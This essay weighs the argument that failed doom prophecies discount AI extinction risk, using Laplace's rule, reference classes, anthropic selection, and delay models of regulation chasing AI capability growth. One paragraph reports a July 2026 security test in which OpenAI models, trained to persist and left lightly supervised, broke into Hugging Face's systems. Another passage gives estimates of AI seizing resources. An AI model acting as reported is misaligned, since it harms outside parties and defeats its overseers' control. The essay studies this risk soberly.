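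Issues & Insights compares Coxon's prediction with three others, of which only Ehrlich's plainly failed. The sentence about climate change gives humanity five years from 2018 to stop burning fossil fuels if it is to avoid being wiped out. This sets a deadline for acting but no date for the extinction. Carter warned that the world "could" use up its proven reserves of oil by the end of the 1980s. The editors answer that proven reserves in the United States have since grown by 28 per cent. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats reserves as a fixed stock, but Carter was describing a shortage, which is far less severe than human extinction.

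Sherwood Rowland's warning in the 1970s about CFCs and the ozone layer was right, and governments acted on it. When his wife asked him in 1974 how his work was going, he said that it was going very well and that he thought it meant the end of the world. Boudry tells this story in HumanProgress as an example of the period's gloom. Anyone who judged predictions only by whether the world ended would have to count Rowland's as a failure.

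The fears between the two world wars are harder to judge. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air power. He was right to fear the war, which came seven years later, but European civilisation survived it. According to Palladium, the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and the bombed cities of Japan took about a decade to exceed their previous populations.

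The claim that every prediction of ruin has failed is false if ruin includes disasters that kill tens of millions of people. It is true if ruin means only the end of civilisation, but people could hardly be discussing the claim if such a prediction had come true.

Some entries have also never been tested. Fallout from cobalt bombs was supposed to kill everyone if somebody built enough of them, but nobody built any. Nuclear winter requires a nuclear war. Landau-Taylor does have specific evidence against nuclear winter. Smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as predicted, and smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared much faster than the models implied. These observations are better evidence about nuclear winter than any number of other people's failed prophecies.

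### Whether the report belongs on the list

The Limits to Growth is listed among failed doom prophecies largely because people attribute dates to it that it never gave. Some of its claims have held up poorly, but the dates for its main ones have not yet arrived, so it should be counted as undecided and not used as a settled case for either side.

Landau-Taylor acknowledges the caveats in *The Limits to Growth* but describes its claims less accurately. He says it predicted that "all possible sources" of materials such as chromium would be exhausted and that pollution would make the world uninhabitable. The book predicted that minerals would become too expensive, and billions of people survive the collapse it describes. He also writes that the normal operation of industry solved the pollution problem, though he then mentions that most wealthy countries required the improvements by law.

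Removing *The Limits to Growth* from the list of failed prophecies barely weakens the argument. Even with the record corrected, the report is useful to sceptics mainly as an example of intelligent people who wrote carefully and still left most of their readers believing that disaster would come at a particular date.

### What ten or fifty failures are worth

Suppose the list were fair, and every warning on it had failed. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century turns such a record into a probability. Let $p$ be the unknown chance that a warning of this kind comes true, and begin by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If $s$ out of $n$ warnings have come true, the chance for the next one is

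$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no successes, this is the average of $p$, weighted by how well each value explains $n$ failures in a row:

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Ten failures therefore leave a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent, and fifty leave 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. The third column uses another assumption common in statistics, which gives more weight to values of $p$ close to 0 or 1 and leads to $0.5/(n+1)$. The last column starts from Laplace's figure and uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to add specific evidence that is ten times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong.

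| Failed warnings | Laplace's rule | Alternative starting assumption | Laplace's figure after tenfold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 8% | 63% |
| 10 | 8% | 5% | 48% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 32% |
| 50 | 2% | 1% | 16% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% | 9% |

Even if every past doom prophecy failed, the next one has a chance of coming true that would alarm most people if it were the chance of their aeroplane crashing. Landau-Taylor's series has eight entries before AI, which gives a chance of 1 in 10. These figures are only a starting point. Moderately strong evidence about AI can outweigh ten failed prophecies, and evidence against the danger can push the probability far below any in the table.

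The rule assumes that each warning is a separate trial, so fifty retellings of Ehrlich's famine count as one failure. The three nuclear fears in Landau-Taylor's series all went unrealised because the same war did not happen, and overpopulation, depletion and pollution overlap so much that The Limits to Growth put them in a single model. Merging each group reduces the eight cases to four independent ones and raises the chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6. Sceptics can fairly answer that they could also add cases, since minor doom prophecies are easy to find. The result therefore depends largely on how many cases one chooses to count.

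Laplace's rule also assumes that the chance stays the same from one case to the next. Landau-Taylor himself rejects that assumption. He thinks technology's power to destroy is still growing, as people observed after the First World War, and he writes that "surely we are closer today than in 1918". If so, the past cases are not repeated trials of the same risk, and the failure of predictions about biplanes and poison gas is fairly weak evidence about machines that do not yet exist.

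### Which past cases resemble AI

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. A motor insurer uses accidents among similar drivers in the same city, and choosing a slightly different group would change its estimate by perhaps a fifth. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which gives this example, argues that human extinction through AI has no real reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. The essay objects that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

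No one has seen an asteroid impact end a civilisation, but astronomers can still make a sound estimate of the risk. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an asteroid's size to how often one that size arrives, so they can extend the curve to large impacts. There is no such curve for AI, so estimates of AI risk lack this basis.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected the candidates anyway and calculated what each would imply. Some of the results for extinction over fifty years are below.

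| Past cases | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out when a more capable one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect, such as recalled cars | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Other alleged causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

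The averages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of class. The high figure in the top row comes from the large animals that disappeared soon after people reached their continents. Threatening inventions, the closest match to the sceptics' list, give about 4 per cent, even though humanity has survived all of them. Freitas-Groff concludes that most classes do not support a 50 per cent chance of doom, but that they justify concern without any speculation about how AI works. The same exercise gives a much higher chance that AI will take control of resources people now hold, averaging between 16 and 26 per cent.

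A list of failed prophecies is a reference class, so anyone who thinks that no reference class fits AI must also give up the argument from failed prophecies. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is consistent about this. It argues that governments should stop relying on such estimates, and does not replace the high ones with a low one. Less careful sceptics dismiss a forecast of 10 per cent by calling AI unprecedented, and then cite Ehrlich's failed predictions as evidence that the true figure is close to zero.

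Forecasters who give numbers disagree widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among people with a strong record of forecasting other events. Under Laplace's rule, 3 per cent corresponds to about 31 failed warnings and 0.38 per cent to about 260. The second group must therefore have counted a very large number of failed warnings or relied on other evidence as well.

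### Whether anyone could see a fulfilled warning

If a prophecy of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, a paper about particle colliders and cosmic accidents, points out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. Survivors would therefore see a perfect record of failed extinction prophecies however dangerous their past had been.

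*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) puts a number on the effect. Let $P$ be the probability that a catastrophe happened during some past period, and $Q$ the probability that there are still observers afterwards. Among observers, the share who find a catastrophe in their past is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

If the catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of happening and observers survive it one time in ten, the chance that surviving observers find it in their past is 0.05/0.55, or 9 per cent. People who estimated the danger from their own history would put it more than five times too low. If nobody survives, $Q$ is zero and no observer's history includes the catastrophe. Near misses can leave evidence of the danger. By one speculative account mentioned in the paper, the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago cut humanity to about 1,000 people.

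This reply to the sceptics probably fails. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is not biased in this way, because survival is itself evidence that the danger was low, which cancels out the selection effect.

A hypothetical example shows why survival counts as evidence about risk. A million inhabited planets each face ten dangerous technologies in turn. On half the planets, each technology has an even chance of killing everyone, and on the other half the chance is 1 in 100. All the surviving planets have the same history of ten failed warnings, but only about 490 of the dangerous planets survive, compared with about 452,000 of the safer ones. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should be almost certain that it is one of the safer ones.

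Survivor bias is therefore not a good defence of doom prophecies. It is also irrelevant to most of the predictions that sceptics list, because many people would have survived the famines that Ehrlich predicted, or the collapse in World3, and could have reported them. However, survival is evidence only about dangers that people have faced. Nobody has yet lived alongside AI that surpasses people at everything, so our survival so far gives little reassurance about it.

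### What is left of the argument

Sceptics can replace the claim that prophecies of doom always fail with a more modest one. Since the First World War, experts and the public have repeatedly overrated vivid stories of destruction by technology. People should therefore rely on specific evidence and give less weight than they tend to give to frightening scenarios, famous signatories and computer-generated graphs.

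There are good reasons to believe this apart from the list. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, and among those who work on AI safety a high estimate of doom can be a badge of commitment. Good forecasters are no sure remedy. The essay imagines two of them who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1 per cent. On one standard scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. An expert could exaggerate rare disasters for a whole career and keep an excellent record. (Employees of AI companies have an obvious motive to err the other way, which the essay does not weigh.)

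Landau-Taylor asks for a full argument about AI risk, without critical steps "handwaved away". Every step would need specifics, from the claim that systems far more capable than people will arrive soon to the claim that nobody could stop them. The request is reasonable, provided that it doesn't require certainty.

Some sceptics have accepted the same burden and argue about AI directly. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) regard climate change as a real threat to humanity's existence, so they cannot use the list of failed prophecies, which regularly includes it. They dispute a prediction by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and then accelerate sharply. They argue that progress also depends on chips, data and training environments, and that a bottleneck in any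 of these could delay it. They also examine an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. They blame OpenAI, which had trained the models to persist, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision.

Both points have force, but neither supports their conclusion that any rational estimate of doom should be "vanishingly slim". A possible bottleneck makes rapid self-improvement less likely, but the chance would be tiny only if there were good reason to expect the bottleneck. They ask why machines should discover how to build a greater intelligence when people have not. Developers already train systems to do things that no one knows how to program by hand, so their not knowing the method is a weak guarantee that machines won't find it. Even if OpenAI was careless, the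 incident shows that a system under a real company's supervision can do serious harm in pursuit of a goal, without any malice. Whether better supervision would contain a much more capable system depends on facts about AI, not on how the 1972 predictions turned out.

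## How people who fear AI catastrophe use the report

People who fear an AI catastrophe see *The Limits to Growth*, which sceptics consider a failed forecast, as a reasoned warning that critics caricatured and the public then forgot. Some environmental writers go further and claim that dangerous AI is itself a product of the economic growth the book warned about. The complaint that critics were unfair is well founded, but people usually conclude much more from it than it supports.

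### A researcher who changed his mind

In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser wanted to know whether anyone can usefully act on a danger that is decades away. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that worked on keeping future AI under control. He reasoned that if narrowly targeted action so far ahead usually fails or backfires, improving institutions in general might be better than paying for mathematics about safe AI. He asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to look for past cases and suggested *The Limits to Growth* as one. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser 2013) contains their emails.

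Sinick at first judged the book from what others had written about it. Within a week he had decided that the project was doomed from the start, and he considered the investigation complete. The three authors whose ages he could find were about 31, 30 and 27, two of the four had not finished their doctorates, and they seemed to have missed the obvious point that industry replaces scarce materials with others. He also thought the case counted against MIRI, whose staff were just as young and inexperienced. Muehlhauser answered that age and prestige allow only a guess, and asked whether the authors had really missed substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter.

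Sinick then read the book and reversed his verdict. In *Notes on “The Limits to Growth” and surrounding material*, which he posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, he called himself "very impressed by the book's epistemic standard". He found that the authors discuss substitution at length. They argue that substitutes would not stop pollution, and that removing the last traces of a pollutant costs far more than removing the first. He blamed both sympathisers and critics for misrepresenting them.

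He had used the book as an argument against MIRI, but after reading it he thought MIRI could learn from its authors. They too had faced a threat that had no precedent on that scale and could arrive with little notice because it grew exponentially.

Sinick went slightly too far in the other direction when he wrote that *The Limits to Growth* makes very few strong claims, if any. It did say that growth would certainly stop within a century unless the system changed. The likeness he saw to MIRI is also in circumstances rather than evidence, since anyone who predicts a sudden disaster of a new kind is in the same position, including people who are wrong. His emails are more useful as a record of how caricature nearly led someone whose task was to check the book to dismiss it unread.

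### Butterick's tradition of serious warnings

Matthew Butterick, an American lawyer and typographer, complains in *The collapse of complex societies* that people who mock "AI doomers" overlook an older and intellectually serious literature on how technology might ruin civilisation. He traces that literature back to *The Limits to Growth*. He distinguishes unsupported prophecies from reasoned arguments that particular human decisions and habits will lead to ruin.

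His other example is a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, also called *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. Tainter argued that societies become more complex as they develop, and that each addition takes more resources and achieves less than the one before. Eventually a society uses so much to maintain itself that it can no longer absorb a war, an epidemic or a natural disaster. He thought no country could escape by slowing its own growth, because a rival would then dominate it. This argument is more relevant to AI than anything in World3, which doesn't model separate countries. Companies and governments commonly give the same reason for refusing to slow AI development alone.

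Butterick's distinction helps a reader decide which warnings to examine, but not which ones are true. Ehrlich also reasoned from human habits, and the famines he predicted never came. Butterick also overstates the support for the 1972 book. He lists its sequels and the 2023 recalibration as further runs that end in collapse, but they all used versions of the same model, so they don't independently confirm its results. His essay gives readers a reason to listen to warnings about AI, but it says almost nothing about how AI works and so gives them no reason to believe those warnings.

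### AI as a product of growth

Dave Rollo works for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which campaigns for an economy that stays the same size. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo (2026) asks why companies are racing to build general AI when narrow systems, such as programs that read medical scans, are already useful and much safer. His main answer is that a machine that could do every job around the clock would vastly increase output, and investors expect trillions of dollars in return. The pursuit of growth therefore pushes developers to build the most dangerous kind of AI, and to hurry.

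Rollo also compares the threat from AI with what people have done to other species. People and their livestock now make up 95 per cent of the mass of the world's mammals, because people were clever enough to take the land and materials they wanted. He argues that a superintelligent machine would need materials and energy too, and could displace people in the same way. He calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". Rollo sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which in June 2026 became the first city to adopt a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

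O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make an academic version of the argument in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They hold that nobody can expect AI to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it doesn't. They want developers to build systems that stop once a result is good enough, instead of pushing it as far as possible, and to prefer tools to systems that act by themselves. They also want caps on resource use, since a factory that becomes more efficient usually uses the savings to produce more.

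Their weakest claim is that developers in a growth economy "would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". Developers train models to predict text and complete tasks, and a model doesn't automatically acquire the aims of the company that trains it. The usual argument for AI catastrophe is about AI developing aims that nobody chose, which could happen as easily in a charity's laboratory as in a company's.

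Growth plausibly explains much of the hurry to develop AI. But Rollo also names a geopolitical arms race as a cause, and the atomic bomb was a government project not undertaken for profit. If the world gave up economic growth, it would have less money for computers, but governments could still race each other. Rollo shares the suspicion of growth in *The Limits to Growth*, as do O'Neill and colleagues, but their arguments don't depend on World3.

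### What the Club of Rome and the authors say about AI

The Finnish futures researcher Sirkka Heinonen treated AI as a danger on a par with climate change in *All we need is futures resilience* (2023), a Club of Rome blog post that gives her own views and not the Club's. She complained that the public had not taken the 1972 report's message seriously, and hoped that AI could also help to fight climate change.

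In March 2026 more than forty people signed the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, including the Club's co-president, Paul Shrivastava, its secretary general, and Ugo Bardi, who has long defended the 1972 book. They asked for a special session on AGI, which they think could threaten human civilisation without proper oversight. In the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Shrivastava linked this warning to earlier ones. He said people who have studied long-term risks for decades "recognise the pattern" that by the time nobody can deny a threat, little time remains to act on it.

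The letter doesn't mention *The Limits to Growth*. Its signatories rely on statements by AI researchers and executives, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 per cent. The Club therefore lends its reputation to the warning but adds no new evidence. The signatories also don't share Rollo's view of growth, since they expect well-managed AGI to bring unprecedented advances in economics and medicine.

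Dennis Meadows, Randers and Behrens did not sign. The surviving authors seem to have said very little in public about AI catastrophe. About fifty years after the book, Randers told the podcast Remarkable that the world's five great problems were poverty, inequality, the disempowerment of women, the loss of nature and climate change. Reboot Business' *Dennis Meadows* (2025) is an hour-long conversation about resilience and physical limits that does not mention AI. Donella Meadows died in 2001. None of the book's authors is known to have supported its use in arguments about AI.

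### What follows from a dismissed warning

Some people who fear AI catastrophe argue that critics dismissed *The Limits to Growth* by caricaturing it, when it deserved a proper answer. They say critics now mock warnings about AI in much the same way, so people should believe those warnings more than they do.

Being dismissed is not evidence that a warning is right. If 10 of 100 warnings are true, and critics dismiss 8 of the 10 true ones and 81 of the 90 false ones, then 8 of the 89 dismissed warnings are true, or 9 per cent. A dismissed warning is therefore slightly less likely to be true than the average warning. If a reader then discovers that the critics of one warning attacked something it never claimed, the reader should disregard the attack and return to 10 per cent, because the critics would have written the same attack whether the warning was true or false. Correcting a caricature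 of a warning about AI removes a bad reason to disbelieve it, but any reason to believe it has to come from the evidence about AI.

Writers who list only neglected dangers make the same mistake as sceptics who list only false alarms. Richard Heinberg, who writes about ecological limits, calls for an end to AI in *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (Resilience, 2026), an article he first published in 2024. He lists cars, the atomic bomb and toxic chemicals as technologies that people might have stopped or restrained in time, but includes none that frightened people and turned out to be mostly harmless.

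For many people, the book also shows that a society can ignore a warning for decades. Heinberg, in *Dennis Meadows on the 50th anniversary*, blames this on powerful people with an interest in growth. But the book sold millions of copies and reached the head of the European Commission, so it is too simple to say that it was ignored.

Randers does not blame caricature for the book's limited effect. He told Remarkable that he once helped to start a Norwegian party that asked voters to pay now to solve the climate problem for people living 30 to 60 years later. It won 3 per cent of the vote. By his account, voters understood the proposal and rejected it. If he is right, clearer writing in 1972 would have changed little. The obstacle may be smaller for AI, because the people who make sacrifices to slow it down could also be the ones who escape the harm, though they would also give up benefits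 that they expect within a few years.

Sinick looked at an older prediction that was neglected. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and according to a draft that Muehlhauser quoted, he came within 2°C of the right answer. Hardly anyone acted on it. But Arrhenius greatly underestimated how fast emissions would grow, and he expected the warming to do people good. A government that had believed everything he wrote might have encouraged people to burn more coal. Someone can be right about how a danger works, be ignored, and still give bad advice. The same could be true of *The Limits to Growth*, which recommended halting industrial growth, or of people who now propose particular ways to slow AI.

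In any case, people who warn of AI catastrophe are hardly lonely, neglected prophets. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of computer scientists gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The heads of several leading companies have given similar figures. The people who build a technology can also be mistaken about it, but their concern is better evidence than mockery from outsiders.

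The strongest lesson from the report is that careful authors lose control of how others read them. Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025) attributes much of the hostility toward the report to its title alone, which put "limits" next to "growth". *AI 2027* had a similar problem with the year in its title. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI avoided this problem in 2025 by calling their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which states a condition but no date.

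Soares said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that he is very uncertain about the timing. He compared himself to Leo Szilard, who foresaw in the 1930s that nuclear chain reactions would bring ruin but could not have named 1945 as the year of the first bomb. Because Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, nobody will be able to quote a failed one against them, but readers also have fewer chances to find out if the warning is wrong.

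### Rival catastrophes

A LessWrong reader who replied to *Notes on "The Limits to Growth" and surrounding material* called ecological limits and hostile AI "rivals for the trophy of worst existential risk". The reader thought that people who fear one are deeply suspicious of people who fear the other, although both groups take exponential trends seriously and complain that society doesn't.

The suspicion reflects a real disagreement. If industry starts to decline soon for lack of resources, companies will struggle to build ever larger data centres. If AI soon surpasses people at everything, it may find substitutes for scarce materials, or kill everyone, long before the ores run out. The more confident someone is that one of these disasters will happen in the next decade or two, the less likely they should consider the other.

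Some writers on the ecological side therefore doubt the danger from superintelligence. In *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information*, Ahmed sees little evidence that a godlike machine is possible and worries instead about the manipulation of information. In *After the alarm artificial intelligence metacrisis and societal collapse*, Bendell (2025) thinks many concerns about AI call for better policy and education, not for rejecting the technology. Others hope that one disaster will prevent the other. Rollo describes a book in which Michael Harvey hopes resource shortages will halt the merging of people with machines. A reader of Rollo replied that she had once hoped for something similar, but now expected technology companies to get first claim on whatever energy was left.

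Nate Hagens, who presents The Great Simplification and usually discusses energy and ecology, raised this doubt with Soares directly. Hagens said that AI depends on electricity and on supply chains across six continents, which seem more fragile to him every month. Soares said he would gladly take the extra time if a collapse of supply chains stopped AI. But he didn't want to count on it, because training a model takes as much electricity as a city while a person runs on about 100 watts, so AI need not always use as much energy as it does now.

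A rough calculation shows the size of that gap. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for a year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. A person who uses 100 watts from birth to age twenty needs about 17,500, or one fifty-thousandth as much. The comparison proves that far more efficient learning is physically possible, but not that anyone will soon achieve it with chips. It is also relevant to only half of Hagens's question, because a more efficient program would still need chips. If the factories that make them closed, developers would have only the chips already installed, until those wore out.

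## Overshoot, delay and exponential growth applied to AI

AI needs chips, buildings and power stations, so researchers can add it to World3 as another source of resource use and pollution. They can also use World3's reasoning without its equations, treating AI's abilities as the growing stock and safety research or regulation as the balancing loop that responds late. Only this second use bears on AI catastrophe, because measuring pollution from data centres doesn't show whether people will keep control of the AI systems inside them.

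### Data centres in World3-03

Data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 per cent of the world's supply. *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (Borenstein, 2026) reports a United Nations University forecast that their pollution and use of energy and water will double in four years. After six such doublings, in 2049, they would use nearly as much electricity as the whole world generates today. Like the 1972 projection of Japan's income, this extrapolation is mainly useful for asking what will slow the growth.

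At a June 2025 workshop on computing and ecological limits, Guliyeva and colleagues presented a version of World3-03 that includes data centres. They assumed that a share of industrial output goes to AI, and converted this spending into long-lived pollution using one factor for carbon emissions and another for toxic electronic waste. Both factors shrink as hardware improves, down to a fixed minimum. The model adds AI's pollution to that of industry and farming. The table shows how far the results exceed those of the standard run.

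| Year | Long-lived pollution | Ecological footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | 0.0% |
| 2040 | +3.8% | +8.4% |
| 2060 | +21.7% | +7.1% |
| 2080 | +37.3% | +3.8% |
| 2100 | +45.4% | +10.7% |

AI raises peak pollution by only 4 per cent, so the 45 per cent difference in 2100 is less alarming than it looks. By 2100, industry in the standard run has long since collapsed and pollution is falling. Pollution from AI slows that fall, so the percentage difference grows even as total pollution declines.

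Guliyeva and colleagues tested whether variables that increase pollution would increase it in the model. They found that it did increase, but the direction of this result was certain in advance. They call the work a proof of concept, and warn that new evidence could change any of their coefficients by a factor of ten. They did not change resources, land or productivity, although AI might affect the world more through these than through pollution. They also used the standard run, in which resource depletion ends growth, so extra pollution was unlikely to change the outcome. The double-resources run, in which pollution ends growth, would have been a more informative test.

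Their method may also count some pollution twice, because World3 already includes pollution from industry, which presumably uses computers. The builders of En-ROADS, a climate simulator, avoided this problem. Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence (AI) FAQs* explains that they separated data centres from the industrial energy use already in the simulator, so its baseline temperature stayed the same. Users of En-ROADS can also vary how much AI boosts the economy, which could raise or lower total emissions far more than the data centres do.

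### A model of pausing AI

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, built a system-dynamics model of AI development and the politics of pausing it. In its main reinforcing loop, more capable AI attracts investment and helps developers build better AI. Better AI also helps safety researchers, who try to keep systems under control. If AI harms people or becomes harder to control, the public grows angry and governments pass laws that slow development. Activists speed up the passage of these laws, and companies with money at stake obstruct it. In another reinforcing loop, the companies' growth pays for lobbying that protects their growth.

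In this model, many steps separate a dangerous advance from a law, and each step delays and weakens the response. The team therefore thinks that modest transparency laws could matter a great deal if they let governments react sooner to the next incident. It thinks politicians who do more than voters demand, or a public that overreacts, could also help, because amplifying the response at one step can make up for weakening at others.

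The team's clearest result comes from a much smaller model with only two stocks, capacity and a limiter that holds it back. Let $C$ be what AI systems can do and $L$ what safeguards and laws can cope with. Two equations reproduce the behaviour that the team describes:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a(C-L), \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = b(C-L).$$

Here $a$ measures how strongly uncontrolled capacity feeds its own growth, and $b$ how strongly people respond to it. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap $G = C - L$:

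$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (a-b)\,G, \qquad G(t) = G_0\,e^{(a-b)t}.$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, the gap grows exponentially and so does capacity. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows in a straight line. If $b$ is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off at

$$C_0 + \frac{a\,G_0}{b-a}.$$

Suppose there is no limiter at the start. If the response is 10 per cent stronger than the growth, capacity stops growing at 11 times its initial level. If the response is twice as strong, capacity stops growing at twice that level. The starting levels affect how high capacity goes, but whether it stops depends only on whether $b$ exceeds $a$.

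In the equations, capacity stops growing once the limiter catches up. That assumption fits a binding legal limit better than safety research, which doesn't by itself prevent anyone from building a stronger system.

### When the response comes late

This small model has no delay, because people respond at every moment to the gap as it is. Suppose instead that they respond to the gap as it was $T$ years ago, the time it takes to notice a problem, agree on it and act. Then

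$$\frac{dG}{dt} = a\,G(t) - b\,G(t-T).$$

In the delayed model, a response weaker than the growth still fails, as before. A response can now also be too strong, just as shops waiting for late deliveries can order too much and then too little. The gap then swings back and forth more widely each time. To find where this begins, look for a strength at which the swings neither grow nor shrink, so that $G = \cos \omega t$. Putting this into the equation and matching the two sides gives

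$$a = b\cos\omega T, \qquad \omega = b\sin\omega T.$$

Write $\theta$ for $\omega T$. Dividing the first equation by the second, and multiplying by $T$, gives

$$aT = \frac{\theta}{\tan\theta}.$$

The gap therefore closes only if

$$a < b < \frac{a}{\cos\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the solution between 0 and 90 degrees, measured in radians. In that range $\tan\theta$ is always larger than $\theta$, so a solution exists only when $aT$ is below 1. As $aT$ approaches 1, $\theta$ shrinks to zero, $\cos\theta$ rises to 1, and the upper limit comes down to meet the lower one. Once $aT$ reaches 1, no strength of response closes the gap for good. The mathematician N. D. Hayes proved the general form of this condition in 1950.

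| Growth rate × delay ($aT$) | Response strengths that work, as multiples of $a$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (no delay) | Anything above 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 15 |
| 0.25 | 1 to 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 1 or more | None |

As in the basic overshoot formula, only the product of growth rate and delay matters. If capacity would double every $D$ months when unchecked, then $a = \ln 2/D$, and the delay must be shorter than $D/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 doubling times.

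The table also shows that the overreaction the team hopes for helps only when the delay is short. When the delay is long, a stronger response replaces steady growth with violent swings, such as a ban prompted by an earlier scare or a repeal prompted by an earlier calm period.

However, the result applies only to a response that relaxes when the gap closes. The gap reaches zero at least once if $b$ exceeds $e^{aT-1}/T$, a threshold that rises steeply with the delay. A government that kept its limit in place from then on would have stopped the growth. The result also assumes that people wait for the gap to appear before they act. Laws that take effect automatically when a system passes some test would shorten $T$, because people would already have decided what to do.

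### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of growth in their capabilities. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

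Two years is not long for a government to respond. The European Union's AI Act took more than three from proposal to entry into force. At METR's rate, two years contain 24/3.6, or about 6.7, doublings, and

$$2^{6.7} \approx 100.$$

A law written in response to today's models would therefore take effect when models could handle tasks about 100 times as long. If the gap in the small model grew at this rate, $aT$ would be 4.6, far above 1, and the longest tolerable delay would be a little over five months. A limit that never relaxed could stop the growth only if the response were about eight times as strong as the growth, and the response would begin only after the gap had grown a hundredfold.

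This is only an illustration, because task length does not measure danger. A system that can finish a month of programming is not a hundred times as dangerous as one that can finish a few hours' work. Danger also depends on the system's aims, what its developers let it access and how closely they monitor it. Using the small model requires the growth rate of uncontrolled capacity, which nobody has measured.

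Even as a measure of ability, task length is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a doubling of task length is not a fixed amount of progress. Models are also weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

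The doubling time is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But exponential growth magnifies small errors, so a doubling time 10 per cent longer or shorter than 3.6 months would change the hundredfold increase to about 70-fold or 170-fold.

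Progress in everyday work may be much slower than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason to doubt the factor of 100, but growth would have to be slower still for a two-year response to be fast enough. In the small model, doubling would have to take more than about 17 months.

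### What a pause does

The small model has no safety research that accumulates while development stands still, so it cannot test the usual case for a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, supplies this missing piece with separate stocks for AI capability and safety knowledge. Capability $F$ runs from 0, when AI can do the programming in AI research, to 1, when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Its growth depends on computing power and on how much AI already helps with the research. Safety knowledge $S$ grows with safety research. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

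$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

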